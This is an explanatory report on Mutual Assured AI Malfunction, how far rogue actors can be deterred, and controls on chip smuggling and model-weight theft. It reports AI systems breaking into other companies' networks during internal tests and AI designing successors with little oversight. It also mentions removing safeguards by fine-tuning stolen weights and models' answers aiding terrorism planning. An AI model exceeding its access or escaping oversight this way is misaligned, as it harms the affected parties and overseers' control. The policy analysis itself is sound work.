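# How rogue actors with advanced AI weaken deterrence between states, and what stopping chip smuggling and model theft can do about it

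## What do deterrence, rogue actors and AI capabilities mean here?

Deterrence means discouraging someone, usually a state, from doing something by changing what they expect to result from it. Nuclear-armed states have relied on it since the 1950s to avoid war with one another. Some strategists now think that states building advanced artificial intelligence will deter one another similarly, by threatening to sabotage any rival project that aims at dominance. The same strategists worry that threats that restrain a great power may do little to deter terrorists, criminals and small isolated states, who might get advanced AI by smuggling the specialised chips it runs on or by stealing finished systems. This section defines the terms from strategy and computing needed to judge how serious that problem is and whether stopping smuggling and theft would solve it, since people often use these terms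 loosely.

### Punishment and denial

The idea of deterrence comes from criminology. In a 2021 volume edited by Osinga and Sweijs, Lawrence Freedman, a historian of strategy at King's College London, traces it to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. Bentham assumed that criminals weigh costs and benefits, and proposed the word "determent". Freedman also defines deterrence in terms of costs and benefits, saying that A deters B when A convinces B that the likely costs of an action exceed what B hopes to gain from it.

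A state can therefore deter an adversary by raising the expected costs of an act or by reducing the expected gains. Deterrence by punishment means preventing an act by threatening to impose costs on whoever commits it, as when a government threatens to bomb an invader's capital. Deterrence by denial means preventing an act by making it unlikely to succeed, for example by putting tanks and minefields across the invasion route. The Royal Australian Navy's *Deterrence by Denial* (2025), an annotated bibliography, dates the first definition of the two terms to 1960.

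Most of the classic studies judge denial more dependable than punishment, according to Mazarr, a RAND Corporation political scientist who wrote another chapter of the same volume. An attacker can see tanks in its path, but it may convince itself that the defender won't carry out a punishment that risks a wider war. Denial need not be complete to deter. In 1959 the theorist Glenn Snyder thought that American troops in Europe could not hold off a full Soviet attack but still helped to deter one, because they ruled out a quick, easy seizure of territory and made escalation more likely.

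Denial also works against attackers nobody can identify, which matters a good deal for AI. A hospital that fixes the flaws in its software becomes harder for anyone to hack. Freedman makes this point about covert and cyber operations, where defenders can build in protection beforehand but will struggle to punish attackers they can't accurately identify.

The word "denial" can be confusing because people also speak of denying terrorists a weapon, which is nonproliferation. Both kinds of deterrence work by persuading someone who could act not to. Nonproliferation, meaning policy that keeps a dangerous capability from spreading to more actors, takes away the means to act, so it works without changing anyone's mind.

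### What a threat of punishment requires

Deterrence by punishment depends on a lot being true of the person threatened. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) summarises the requirements that the economist Thomas Schelling set out during the Cold War. Adding Freedman's point about the guilty party gives five conditions.

1. The deterring state must be able to identify the attacker. Specialists call this attribution. A state that cannot tell who struck it has nobody to strike back at, and an attacker who expects to stay anonymous can discount the threat in advance.
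2. The attacker must value something that the state can hit, such as a capital city, an army, a bank balance or the leader's own life. The state also has to know what that something is.
3. The attacker must weigh costs. Schelling wrote that deterrence depends on the target's "rationality and self-discipline". Even a target that does weigh costs may attack if holding back looks worse: Japan's leaders in 1941 believed that their country faced ruin, and went to war with a stronger United States.
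4. The attacker must believe the threat, which means believing that the state has both the means and the will to carry it out. Mazarr partly traces the invasions of South Korea in 1950 and Kuwait in 1990 to Washington's unwillingness to commit itself beforehand to a response.
5. The attacker must believe the promise that comes with the threat, namely that the state will leave it alone if it holds back. Somebody who expects punishment either way has no reason for restraint.

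Governments tend to neglect the promise. *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to Reid Pauly's book *The Art of Coercion*, counts thirteen times as many threats as assurances in the average US National Security Strategy since 1987. Pauly's example of the harm this can do is Iraq in the 1990s. Saddam Hussein destroyed his weapons programme and admitted inspectors, then concluded that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions. He told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", and he chose defiance. Pauly also describes an assurance dilemma, in which whatever a state does to make its threat more believable tends to make its promise less believable.

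Pauly cites various counts in which American threats succeeded between 18 and 31 per cent of the time. These figures cover coercion broadly, including compellence (forcing someone to change what they are already doing), and are a poor guide to deterrence in quiet times. When deterrence works, nothing happens, and Freedman points out that it is hard to be sure the threat was the reason.

### The model case: mutual assured destruction

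The nuclear standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union eventually met these conditions about as well as any relationship has. In the mid-1950s, analysts at RAND showed that a well-designed surprise attack on a country's nuclear weapons might leave it unable to retaliate, so two large arsenals were not enough to keep the peace stable. Each side also needed a second-strike capability, meaning forces that could absorb a first strike and still hit back. Both came to rely heavily on missile submarines, which were very hard to find and destroy.

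Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, defined "Assured Destruction" while preparing the budget for fiscal year 1968. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* describes it as the "clear and unmistakable ability" to destroy Soviet or Chinese society even after a surprise attack. When both sides have that ability, the destruction is mutual and neither can win. McNamara estimated that a Soviet attack on both military and urban targets in 1971 would kill 30 to 45 per cent of the American population.

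The Cold War came close to meeting all five conditions. A volley of missiles from Soviet territory would have left little doubt about who launched it. Both governments had cities, armies and regimes to lose, and both could weigh the consequences of an attack. Submarines made retaliation believable. The promise was the weakest condition, since each side had to trust that the other would not strike first if left in peace. McNamara observed that the Soviets seemed to see American forces as a potential first-strike threat, just as Americans saw theirs. Analysts also worried about faulty warning systems and unauthorised orders, which no threat can deter. Freedman allows that the world might have avoided a third world war without nuclear weapons, though he thinks they were a vital source of restraint at crucial moments.

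This is the model that the proposal for AI, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), adapts in its name and in its logic.

### Who counts as a rogue actor

That proposal comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper by an AI safety researcher, a former chief executive of Google and the founder of a company that supplies AI training data. The paper defines rogue actors as "terrorist groups and small pariah states". In this report, a rogue actor is a terrorist group, criminal group or small pariah state that the major powers want to keep from getting advanced AI. This definition adds criminal groups because they could steal or buy the same systems. It does not cover AI systems that have escaped control, which are commonly called "rogue AI".

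The definition of a rogue actor leaves out China. Hendrycks and colleagues treat China as a superpower that the United States must deter, and also as a possible partner in keeping chips away from terrorists. Keeping AI from a rival power is a different problem from keeping it from a rogue actor. A measure that slows a country with its own chip industry and thousands of engineers may be irrelevant to a sect with few resources, and vice versa.

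Rogue actors differ in their aims and in whether they hold territory. A terrorist group causes harm to pursue political or religious aims. Some have governed territory, as Islamic State did in Iraq and Syria, but most hold none. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, lived among the population it attacked when it released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. A criminal group wants money. The harm it causes is usually a by-product, and an extortionist needs victims who can still pay. Criminal groups also lack territory, though they may shelter in a country whose police cannot or will not act against them.

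A pariah state has a capital, an army, a tax base and a government that wants to stay in power. North Korea, which Hendrycks and colleagues use as their example of rogue-state tactics, has taken in billions through hacking and cryptocurrency theft, as a criminal group might, but it has far more to lose. Although its economy is small and it has few allies, it has nuclear weapons and can do serious damage.

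Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, offers a finer scale for developers who must judge, before releasing a model, who might misuse it. It rates actors on six attributes: technical skill, prior knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The brackets for money run from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and those for time from less than a day to more than six months. Scoring the attributes separately shows combinations that a label like "terrorist" hides. A small cell of homegrown extremists, for instance, might have little money or equipment but plenty of knowledge and time.

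The scale's top bracket covers everything above $10 million, so it can include both a rich cult and a nuclear-armed state. The scale also leaves out territory and aims, which is reasonable because Zhang wants to measure what an actor could do with a model. But those two factors matter most for deterrence. Territory gives a retaliating state something to hit, and an actor's aims determine whether it would care about the loss. How far each type of actor can be deterred is disputed.

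### Chips, training and weights

An AI capability is something an AI system can do, such as writing software, finding flaws in it or answering questions about laboratory technique. Many capabilities are both useful and dangerous. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists three technical ingredients that produce them, besides skilled people: data, algorithms (the procedures for learning from the data) and computing power, or compute. Most compute comes from AI chips, which are high-end processors for data centres.

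A model begins as a huge set of numbers with no useful values. During training, chips pass large amounts of text or other data through the model, measure how far its output is from the right answer, and adjust the numbers slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this a very large number of times. The final numbers are the model weights, which hold what the model has learned. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes them as the parameters that define how a model behaves, by adjusting how it prioritises different parts of its input.

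Training needs more computing power than any other stage. A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable in existence at a given time, typically needs tens of thousands of advanced chips, and projects on this scale are hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues describe a Microsoft site in Iowa, of the type that trained OpenAI's GPT-4, which probably had a power capacity above 100 megawatts. They cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres of that size existed in 2023.

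Running a trained model doesn't require repeating the training. The chips use the weights to compute an answer to each user's request. Serving millions of customers takes many chips, but running a single copy takes relatively few. Anyone who has the weights can also alter the model with a little further training, which costs far less than the original training and can remove the developer's safeguards.

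Weights are hard to control because they are a computer file. Anyone who has the file can copy it at almost no cost, and the owner may not notice a theft because the original stays in place. The developer of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, deliberately gives up control. Zhang stresses that the developer can then neither recall the model nor monitor what people do with it. A developer loses the same control when a stolen file leaks onto the internet. Governments have a poor record of containing such information. Sastry and colleagues recall that the United States tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

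Chips are physical objects, so inspectors can count them and whoever houses them can unplug them. Each chip can do only a limited amount of work per second, so one person's use of it displaces another's. Making chips takes some of the most complex factories in the world. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues reported that a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produced, and that Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors. Those shares can shift, but a terrorist group will not build a competing factory.

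The two kinds of control therefore fail in different ways. Smuggled chips arrive in shipments that each add a limited amount of compute, while a single theft can give someone a permanent copy of all of a model's weights. The thief still needs chips to run the model, but far fewer than the developer needed to train it.

### The argument

Hendrycks and colleagues call rogue actors "less predictable" than states, which is a weaker claim than saying that nobody can deter them. They also maintain that deterrence between the great powers depends on keeping destabilising AI in the hands of "rational actors". They argue for nonproliferation because deterrence works on intent, giving an actor reasons not to do harm while leaving it able to. Nobody can rely on the intent of rogue actors, who may be hard to identify, have little to lose or disregard the consequences. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore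 conclude that states must limit what rogue actors can do by keeping advanced chips, model weights and dangerous AI services out of their reach.

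## How would states deter one another from dangerous AI projects?

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposal for how states could deter one another from building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a government would see a rival's attempt as a threat to its own survival, because a rival that succeeded could dominate everyone else, and one that lost control of the system might bring down other countries along with its own. They expect the threatened government to disable the project before it was finished, so a rival that foresaw this would have little reason to start.

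### Why success and failure both threaten a rival

States would fear a rival's success mostly because AI could advance so quickly. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, describes an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human researchers and each generation designs the next. The United States and China may be only months apart in AI, but if a recursion sped up research enough, the country behind might never catch up. The leader might then develop missile defences, drones and cyberweapons faster than anyone could counter them, and perhaps even find a way to disarm a nuclear opponent. It could promise not to use that power, but Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that such a promise from Washington would reassure Russia, for example.

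Specialists disagree about whether superintelligence could cancel a nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon addresses the question in a RAND volume, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), he expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), adds that states can keep nuclear command systems off outside networks, and that a scheme to jam missile launchers with tiny drones would probably leave dozens of warheads usable. But Rendall and colleagues point out that even groundless fears of a first strike could make states quick to launch their own weapons.

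The other fear, loss of control, doesn't depend on the rival's intentions. During a recursion, developers would let AI systems design their successors with very little oversight, and Hendrycks and Khoja think that even the developing country's allies would have reason for alarm. Some evidence of weak control already exists. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed cases in which their systems unexpectedly broke into other companies' networks during internal tests. Those break-ins fell far short of catastrophe, but they give foreign governments a concrete reason to worry.

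Loss of control would also hurt the state that caused it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) includes this harm in a game-theoretic model where the costs of a race can exceed the benefits of winning, and argues that self-interest could then lead states to a moratorium. It would take less of a threat to deter leaders who believed this. MAIM is meant for leaders who don't believe it or who suspect that their rivals don't.

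### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues call attacks on a rival's AI project "maiming attacks" and arrange the options by severity.

1. Espionage: intelligence agencies find out what the rival is building, where, and how far it has got.
2. Covert sabotage: insiders or hackers tamper with the training data, the weights or the training process, so that the finished model disappoints and the developer may not know why.
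3. Overt cyberattack: hackers visibly disrupt the project, for instance by attacking a data centre's cooling or the power plants that supply it.
4. Physical strikes on data centres.
5. Broader hostilities, in which a state threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis sees two uses for an escalation ladder. It gives the target several chances to back down, and it lets an attacker who doesn't know what will work try milder methods first. He also classes the threat to disable a project as deterrence by denial, and says the threat of broader hostilities adds deterrence by punishment.

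MAIM is quite unlike the nuclear standoff that inspired its name. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state acts before the dangerous AI exists. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They reply to critics that MAIM needs neither retaliation nor attribution, because the risk of sabotage can deter a government even if nobody could trace the saboteur. That is right, but the saboteur still has to identify the dangerous project in time to stop it.

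*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another game-theoretic model, helps to show what an AI race lacks without some such threat. In the nuclear version, a state that strikes first has a probability π of disarming its enemy and winning a prize V. If the strike fails, the state suffers damage D. It pays a cost I either way. If waiting is worth roughly zero, striking pays only when the prize exceeds

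V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Suppose I is 10 and D is 1,000. A strike with an even chance of success is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds 1,020. If the enemy puts its missiles on submarines and cuts that chance to one in ten, the prize has to exceed 9,100. A secure second strike therefore makes attacking unattractive for almost any prize, and a more destructive war would raise the threshold further.

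The model's AI race has no second strike. A state that waits doesn't make catastrophe any less likely, because its rival can go ahead anyway. The prospect of disaster therefore restrains nobody, however severe the disaster (D) is. MAIM would change this by giving states an alternative to racing. A government that can wreck a rival's project has less need to finish first, and the rival has less reason to expect to gain from racing.

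### What would keep the standoff stable

Hendrycks and colleagues think states would have to work to maintain the arrangement. They want states to leave their AI projects open to attack, much as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. They also want each side to know the escalation ladder and that the other is ready to use it, so that neither mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. Better cyberweapons would make missiles less necessary. They say companies should build large data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. They also want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, which would help them tell a bid for dominance from a data centre that only runs a chatbot.

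The first of these conditions may also make theft easier. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM is possible today partly because security is lax at most AI laboratories. Delaney suggests that people who favour MAIM should therefore not want the laboratories to reach the highest level of cybersecurity, since weaker defences let rivals watch a project and disable it without missiles. But a laboratory that a foreign intelligence service can enter may be easier for others to enter too. The same paper that supports leaving projects open to sabotage also supports keeping model weights from rogue actors, so its policy needs defences that stop a criminal group but not a great power.

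### Does MAIM already describe relations between AI powers?

Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM both as something states should maintain and as the condition they are already in by default. They are already in it only if states can disable one another's projects, would want to, and know this about one another.

The first is at least partly true. Frontier development depends on billions of dollars' worth of hardware in hot, conspicuous buildings that developers can't easily move underground. Hendrycks and Khoja add that powerful states could block the fragile supply chains for the best chips for months or years. Mazarr is more skeptical, arguing in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. His objection applies to the upper rungs of the ladder,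 but mostly doesn't apply to espionage and covert sabotage.

The evidence for the other two is thin. The United States does not act as if it expects sabotage if it pulls too far ahead. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and find that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Mazarr similarly writes that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, while most reports of Chinese official thinking describe a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Abecassis asked in 2025 why no threats or sabotage were visible beyond export controls.

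Covert sabotage leaves few traces, so states may have tried it even though no cases are public. The lack of public cases is stronger evidence that states aren't deterring one another, because a threat can't deter a government that doesn't know about it. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say that each side's readiness to sabotage the other's AI projects has to be common knowledge. The current situation is better described as mutual vulnerability, which could become deterrence if governments came to fear superintelligence as they expect.

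Delaney estimates how likely China is to deter the United States. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would attack American projects effectively enough to delay them by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that Washington would back down. Multiplying the three gives about 25 per cent. These are one analyst's guesses, but they show that deterrence can be unlikely even when each step is more likely than not.

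### Would a rival see the project in time?

Satellites can photograph data centres and customs officials can count chips, but Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that data centres and chips may be poor guides to AI progress, because progress can also come from better algorithms. His example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model of January 2025 needed far less money and hardware than American frontier models. Senior officials from two American administrations said it surprised them. A foreign intelligence service would also have to watch a dozen or more American laboratories, or penetrate Chinese ones with close ties to the state.

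A government with poor intelligence about a rival's AI projects can miss a breakthrough or attack something harmless, such as a stockpile of chips that China had bought for a national cloud service. A recent case suggests how such a mistaken attack might happen. Biddle writes that in the spring of 2026 an American military analyst used a language model to produce an intelligence report, which wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. US forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship. An agency judging a secret AI project would have to work from evidence at least as ambiguous.

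Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that the inspections they propose would help. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state needs a credible threat to obtain inspections, but can't credibly threaten to punish violations until it can detect them. Ordinary espionage partly solves this, because it can give a state enough information to demand more. However, the state would have the least information when making its first threats, which are also the riskiest.

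### Where is the line?

AI research becomes automated gradually, without a single recognisable event like a missile launch. A developer can therefore keep taking steps that are each too small to justify an attack, which Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, call a "salami slicing" problem. Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line where a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation on its own. Abecassis thinks this is about as late as anyone could act, because the cycle of self-improvement might finish within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years, and that inspections could support an earlier line.

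They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. The United States has never specified how bad a cyberattack on its power grid would have to be to bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken the grid down. The comparison is only partly convincing. Everyone would notice if the grid failed, and only the response would be uncertain. With automated AI research, it may also be unclear whether a state has crossed the line. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of self-reinforcing progress have arguably arrived, given how much AI engineering coding agents already do, yet no government has announced that anyone has crossed a line.

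### What would sabotage achieve?

Developers track a model's performance closely during training, and Abecassis points out that they can go back to a saved copy if they notice interference. An attack on the hardware would have to reach many kinds of machines under different owners before somebody switched off the power. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises that Abecassis watched, players acting as the United States and China sabotaged each other's projects, but both sides usually carried on at a slower pace.

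Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr, raise a more basic problem. A state loses its project whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and is attacked, so it might as well try. The wasted money and the danger that the fight will spread should discourage it, but neither weighs much against the hope of dominating the world or the fear that someone else will. Abecassis concludes that a threat strong enough to work would have to include punishment well beyond the AI project, which is also the most dangerous kind of threat to make.

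Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to race. Such a state would have to spend money and time protecting its data centres, and if it refused inspection and carried on despite milder attacks, others would learn what it intended. They hope to delay destabilising projects for some years, until governments can verify an agreement. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to buy time, but it gives up some of the original claim that the prospect of sabotage would keep rivals from attempting such projects.

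### Who would strike first?

Mazarr and his RAND colleagues fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other for a moment that neither can recognise. Arnold describes how a government that thinks it is close to superintelligence could attack first because it expects to be attacked, and how its rival, knowing this, would try to strike even earlier. Mazarr says MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War by making a first strike the policy.

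Wildeford and Delaney have nearly the opposite worry, that no state would dare to attack a rival's AI project. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine either power going to war over an activity that looks harmless. They allow that this could change if a rival were visibly in the middle of an intelligence explosion, and note that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba. Both worries could therefore be justified at different times. The threat may be too weak to slow a project in its early years, and then become believable when leaders have the least time to think.

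Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics who raise these dangers are describing a race to superintelligence. Without an agreed escalation ladder, they argue, frightened states would still attack one another, with less warning and less chance to stop. Whether that is a good answer depends on what else states could do. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, while each disperses and protects its own systems and keeps the means to retaliate. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience. These plans would remove the vulnerability that MAIM depends on. A later RAND strategy, which Clark (2026) summarises in *Import AI 473*, commits to neither course. It advises Washington to watch foreign AI projects and develop ways to verify agreements while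 the future is so uncertain.

### The condition about rogue actors

All these arguments are about a few governments with a great deal to lose. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that MAIM depends on this, so they require that destabilising AI stay in the hands of rational actors. They write that a clear escalation ladder has little deterrent value if rogue regimes or extremist factions acquire large numbers of AI chips. They conclude that preventing chip smuggling helps preserve the deterrent because it keeps decisions about dangerous AI with more responsible states.

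## Can rogue actors be deterred?

Doubts about deterring rogue actors are older than the worry about AI. In its 2002 National Security Strategy, the Bush administration wrote that "Traditional concepts of deterrence will not work against a terrorist enemy." The political scientists Trager and Zagorcheva (2005), in *Deterring Terrorism*, trace this view to three beliefs: that terrorists are irrational, that they are too committed to fear punishment, and that they have no "return address" where anyone could retaliate. These beliefs fit a suicide bomber better than an extortionist or a government, and different kinds of rogue actor fail different conditions for deterrence by punishment:

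| Condition | Cult seeking mass death | Territorial insurgency | Ransomware gang | Small pariah state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state can identify the attacker | Probably after a mass killing, perhaps not before | Usually | Often only by an online alias | Usually, though less surely for hacking |
| The attacker values something the state can hit | Perhaps nothing it values more than the attack | Territory, fighters, its local cause | Money and its members' freedom | Its capital, army and hold on power |
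| The attacker weighs costs | In part | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The attacker believes the threat | Perhaps, without caring | Yes, if the state has acted before | Doubtful while a government shelters it | Yes for a large attack, less for a small one |
| The attacker believes that restraint will be rewarded | No | Yes, if the state offers terms | Hardly, since the police want it anyway | Doubtful if it expects an attempt to overthrow it |

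### Holding a cause at risk

Trager and Zagorcheva argue that terrorists can be deterred as long as costs influence what they do, even if they don't calculate carefully. Terrorist groups do choose their methods for results. For example, they took up suicide bombing because it had worked against democracies.

Motivation is the harder problem, because a very committed group may not care how many members it loses. But it does care a great deal about its cause. A state can damage that cause without finding any members, for instance by arming the government the group is fighting or pressing that government to refuse concessions.

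This gives the state something to bargain with. The United States listed 42 foreign terrorist organisations in 2005, and the vast majority cared most about a local conflict. The United States could offer to stay out of such a conflict as long as the group kept away from al Qaeda, and threaten to help the group's opponents win if it didn't. Trager and Zagorcheva's main example is the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, an insurgency in the southern Philippines. The Philippine and American governments accommodated some of its political goals, and could take back what they had given if the group helped al Qaeda.

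Another of Trager and Zagorcheva's examples is a deal that later broke down. In 1996, after an Israeli bombardment had driven 400,000 Lebanese north, Hezbollah agreed to stop attacking targets inside Israel, and Israel agreed to stop attacking Lebanese civilians. Trager and Zagorcheva judged that the deal had generally held, but within months of their article, Hezbollah and Israel were at war and rockets were landing across northern Israel. Even so, the ten years of partial restraint were more than one would have expected from the Bush administration's strategy.

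A large attack also needs people who are less committed than the attacker, such as financiers. Trager and Zagorcheva's rule for when someone like that backs out can be written as

qC > pB

A threat deters a person when qC is greater than pB, where q is the chance that the state catches and punishes the person, C is the severity of the punishment, p is the chance that the attack succeeds, and B is the value of success to that person. Suppose B is 100. If a new plan has a one-in-ten chance of success, an expected punishment above 10 is enough to stop a financier. If the attackers are about to strike and the chance is nine in ten, the expected punishment must be above 90. Trager and Zagorcheva therefore want states to threaten people early in a plot, even though early stages are harder to detect. The September 11 plot took about five years of recruiting, fundraising, visa applications and flying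 lessons.

AI could weaken this argument. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, AI lets individuals and small groups do work that used to take more people, expertise, time and money. If a group can use a model instead of a chemist, the state has one fewer person to deter. The model may also raise p by improving the group's plan.

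Deterrence by denial lowers p, and Trager and Zagorcheva think it can work against every type of group. Al Qaeda bombed American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania in 1998 partly because American buildings in the Middle East were better protected. That protection pushed the attackers towards targets they valued less, though it didn't prevent an attack. CSIS describes terrorist groups as cautious, since a failed experiment can expose the whole network. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80 per cent of attacks in the last decade. AI developers' safeguards are a weaker barrier. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* found in a pilot test that almost a third of AI models' answers gave meaningful help with preparing terrorism.

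### Aum Shinrikyo and al Qaeda

Aum Shinrikyo is a hard case for the view that denial deters. The cult set up its first weapons laboratory in 1990, after failing in elections, and sprayed botulinum toxin from trucks near American bases, the Imperial Palace and Japan's parliament. According to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror*, the toxin was harmless and nobody noticed the attacks. In 1993 the cult released anthrax over a neighbourhood, where some pets and birds died but no people were harmed. Bleek concludes in *Aum Shinrikyo’s biological weapons efforts* that repeated failure did not dissuade the cult. It had more success with chemical weapons, and used sarin in the Tokyo subway.

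In terms of the formula, p was close to zero and Aum carried on, but q was close to zero too. Nobody had noticed the early attacks, so nobody had threatened to punish them, and the case provides little evidence about whether punishment would have worked. The public was safe mainly because the cult was bad at making biological weapons. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) documented its difficulties in *Aum Shinrikyo*, drawing on key insiders. An AI model that could solve such problems would remove this protection.

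Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist, told Canadian parliamentarians that he thought deterrence was much harder, though not irrelevant, against a group with no known location that it wants to defend. His testimony, on openparliament.ca, described al Qaeda's efforts to get a nuclear bomb. The group repeatedly tried to get stolen nuclear material and recruit experts, and shortly before September 2001 it tested conventional explosives for the programme in the Afghan desert. Bunn was unpleasantly surprised by how sensible its approach was.

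Before 2001, the United States had made only a weak threat of retaliation against terrorists. Trager and Zagorcheva count about 2,400 anti-American terrorist incidents between 1983 and 1998, and the United States responded with military force to only three. They suggest that Osama bin Laden may have seen the American withdrawals from Lebanon and Somalia as weakness. Even so, they place parts of al Qaeda among the few groups that no threat can deter, because those parts will accept any risk and their goals are directly opposed to those of the United States. Such a group may hold back when threatened, but only to prepare a larger attack.

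After the Tokyo attack, several prominent Americans predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years. When *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) revisited these forecasts, about 25 years after Aum was active, no such attack had occurred. Deterrence may partly explain this, but so may lack of skill, and CSIS adds that most terrorist organisations have shown limited interest in biological mass killing. If lack of skill was the main reason, the absence of attacks so far gives little reassurance once AI can supply that skill.

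### Deterring the suppliers

Litwak (2016), in *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism*, gives up on deterring al Qaeda and Islamic State and focuses on the states they would depend on. A terrorist group could buy a bomb, steal one, or build one from stolen material, and each route requires a government to help or be careless. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and all have a great deal to lose.

Lieber and Press (2013) argue in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* that no government would deliberately give terrorists a nuclear weapon, because it couldn't expect to stay anonymous. A leader who didn't fear retaliation could attack directly. They found that investigators had identified the group behind 97 per cent of past terrorist attacks that killed ten or more people in the United States or a major ally. Their Belfer Center policy brief, *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to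 Terrorists*, puts the figure at 73 per cent for high-casualty attacks anywhere. Governments search harder when more people die, and Leah (2013) notes in *Article Review 25* that the figure falls to between 40 and 45 per cent across attacks of all sizes.

Tracing the group to its sponsor is easy because most groups have only one or two. Lieber and Press wrote that Pakistan was the only sponsor of terrorism with nuclear weapons or enough material to make one. They also found that phone intercepts, informants and tips from allies solve these cases more often than laboratory analysis of the debris does.

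American policy reflects similar thinking. After North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, President Bush warned that the United States would hold it "fully accountable" for passing on nuclear weapons or material. In 2007 his administration had evidence that North Korea had supplied Syria with a prototype reactor, but took no military action, citing the low reliability of the intelligence. Israel bombed the site. The episode shows that doubts about evidence can protect a supplier, although it involved a reactor supplied to a state rather than a bomb given to a non-state group. Litwak suggests telling North Korea explicitly that giving nuclear weapons to a non-state group could lead the United States to overthrow its government by non-nuclear means.

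Theft is a harder case because the state that loses a weapon may have meant no harm. Allison (2005), in *Nuclear Accountability*, sees a clear target for retaliation if a state delivered or sold the bomb, but expects a stolen bomb to lead to demands to lock down nuclear weapons and materials worldwide. Supporters of "expanded deterrence" would also hold the country of origin responsible for theft, and Decker (2011) proposes measuring degrees of guilt. Opponents reply that a government under threat would cooperate less on security and might hide a theft when others needed to know about it. The United States would also not want to commit itself to attacking Russia. Litwak prefers to keep the American response ambiguous, hoping that fear will make governments guard their stocks better. But Leah points out that the supplier might be an individual, such as A.Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist whose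 network passed nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea.

### From bombs to model weights

A government can tell if a warhead is missing by counting its stock, but a count would not reveal stolen model weights, because copying them leaves the original in place. A model also has many more possible sources than a warhead does. CSIS found 368,944 text-generation models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, on 26 May 2026, and a group can download one of them without help from any government.

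Stolen frontier models would have fewer possible sources, but many of these are private American companies, so expanded deterrence would require the US government to threaten its own industry.

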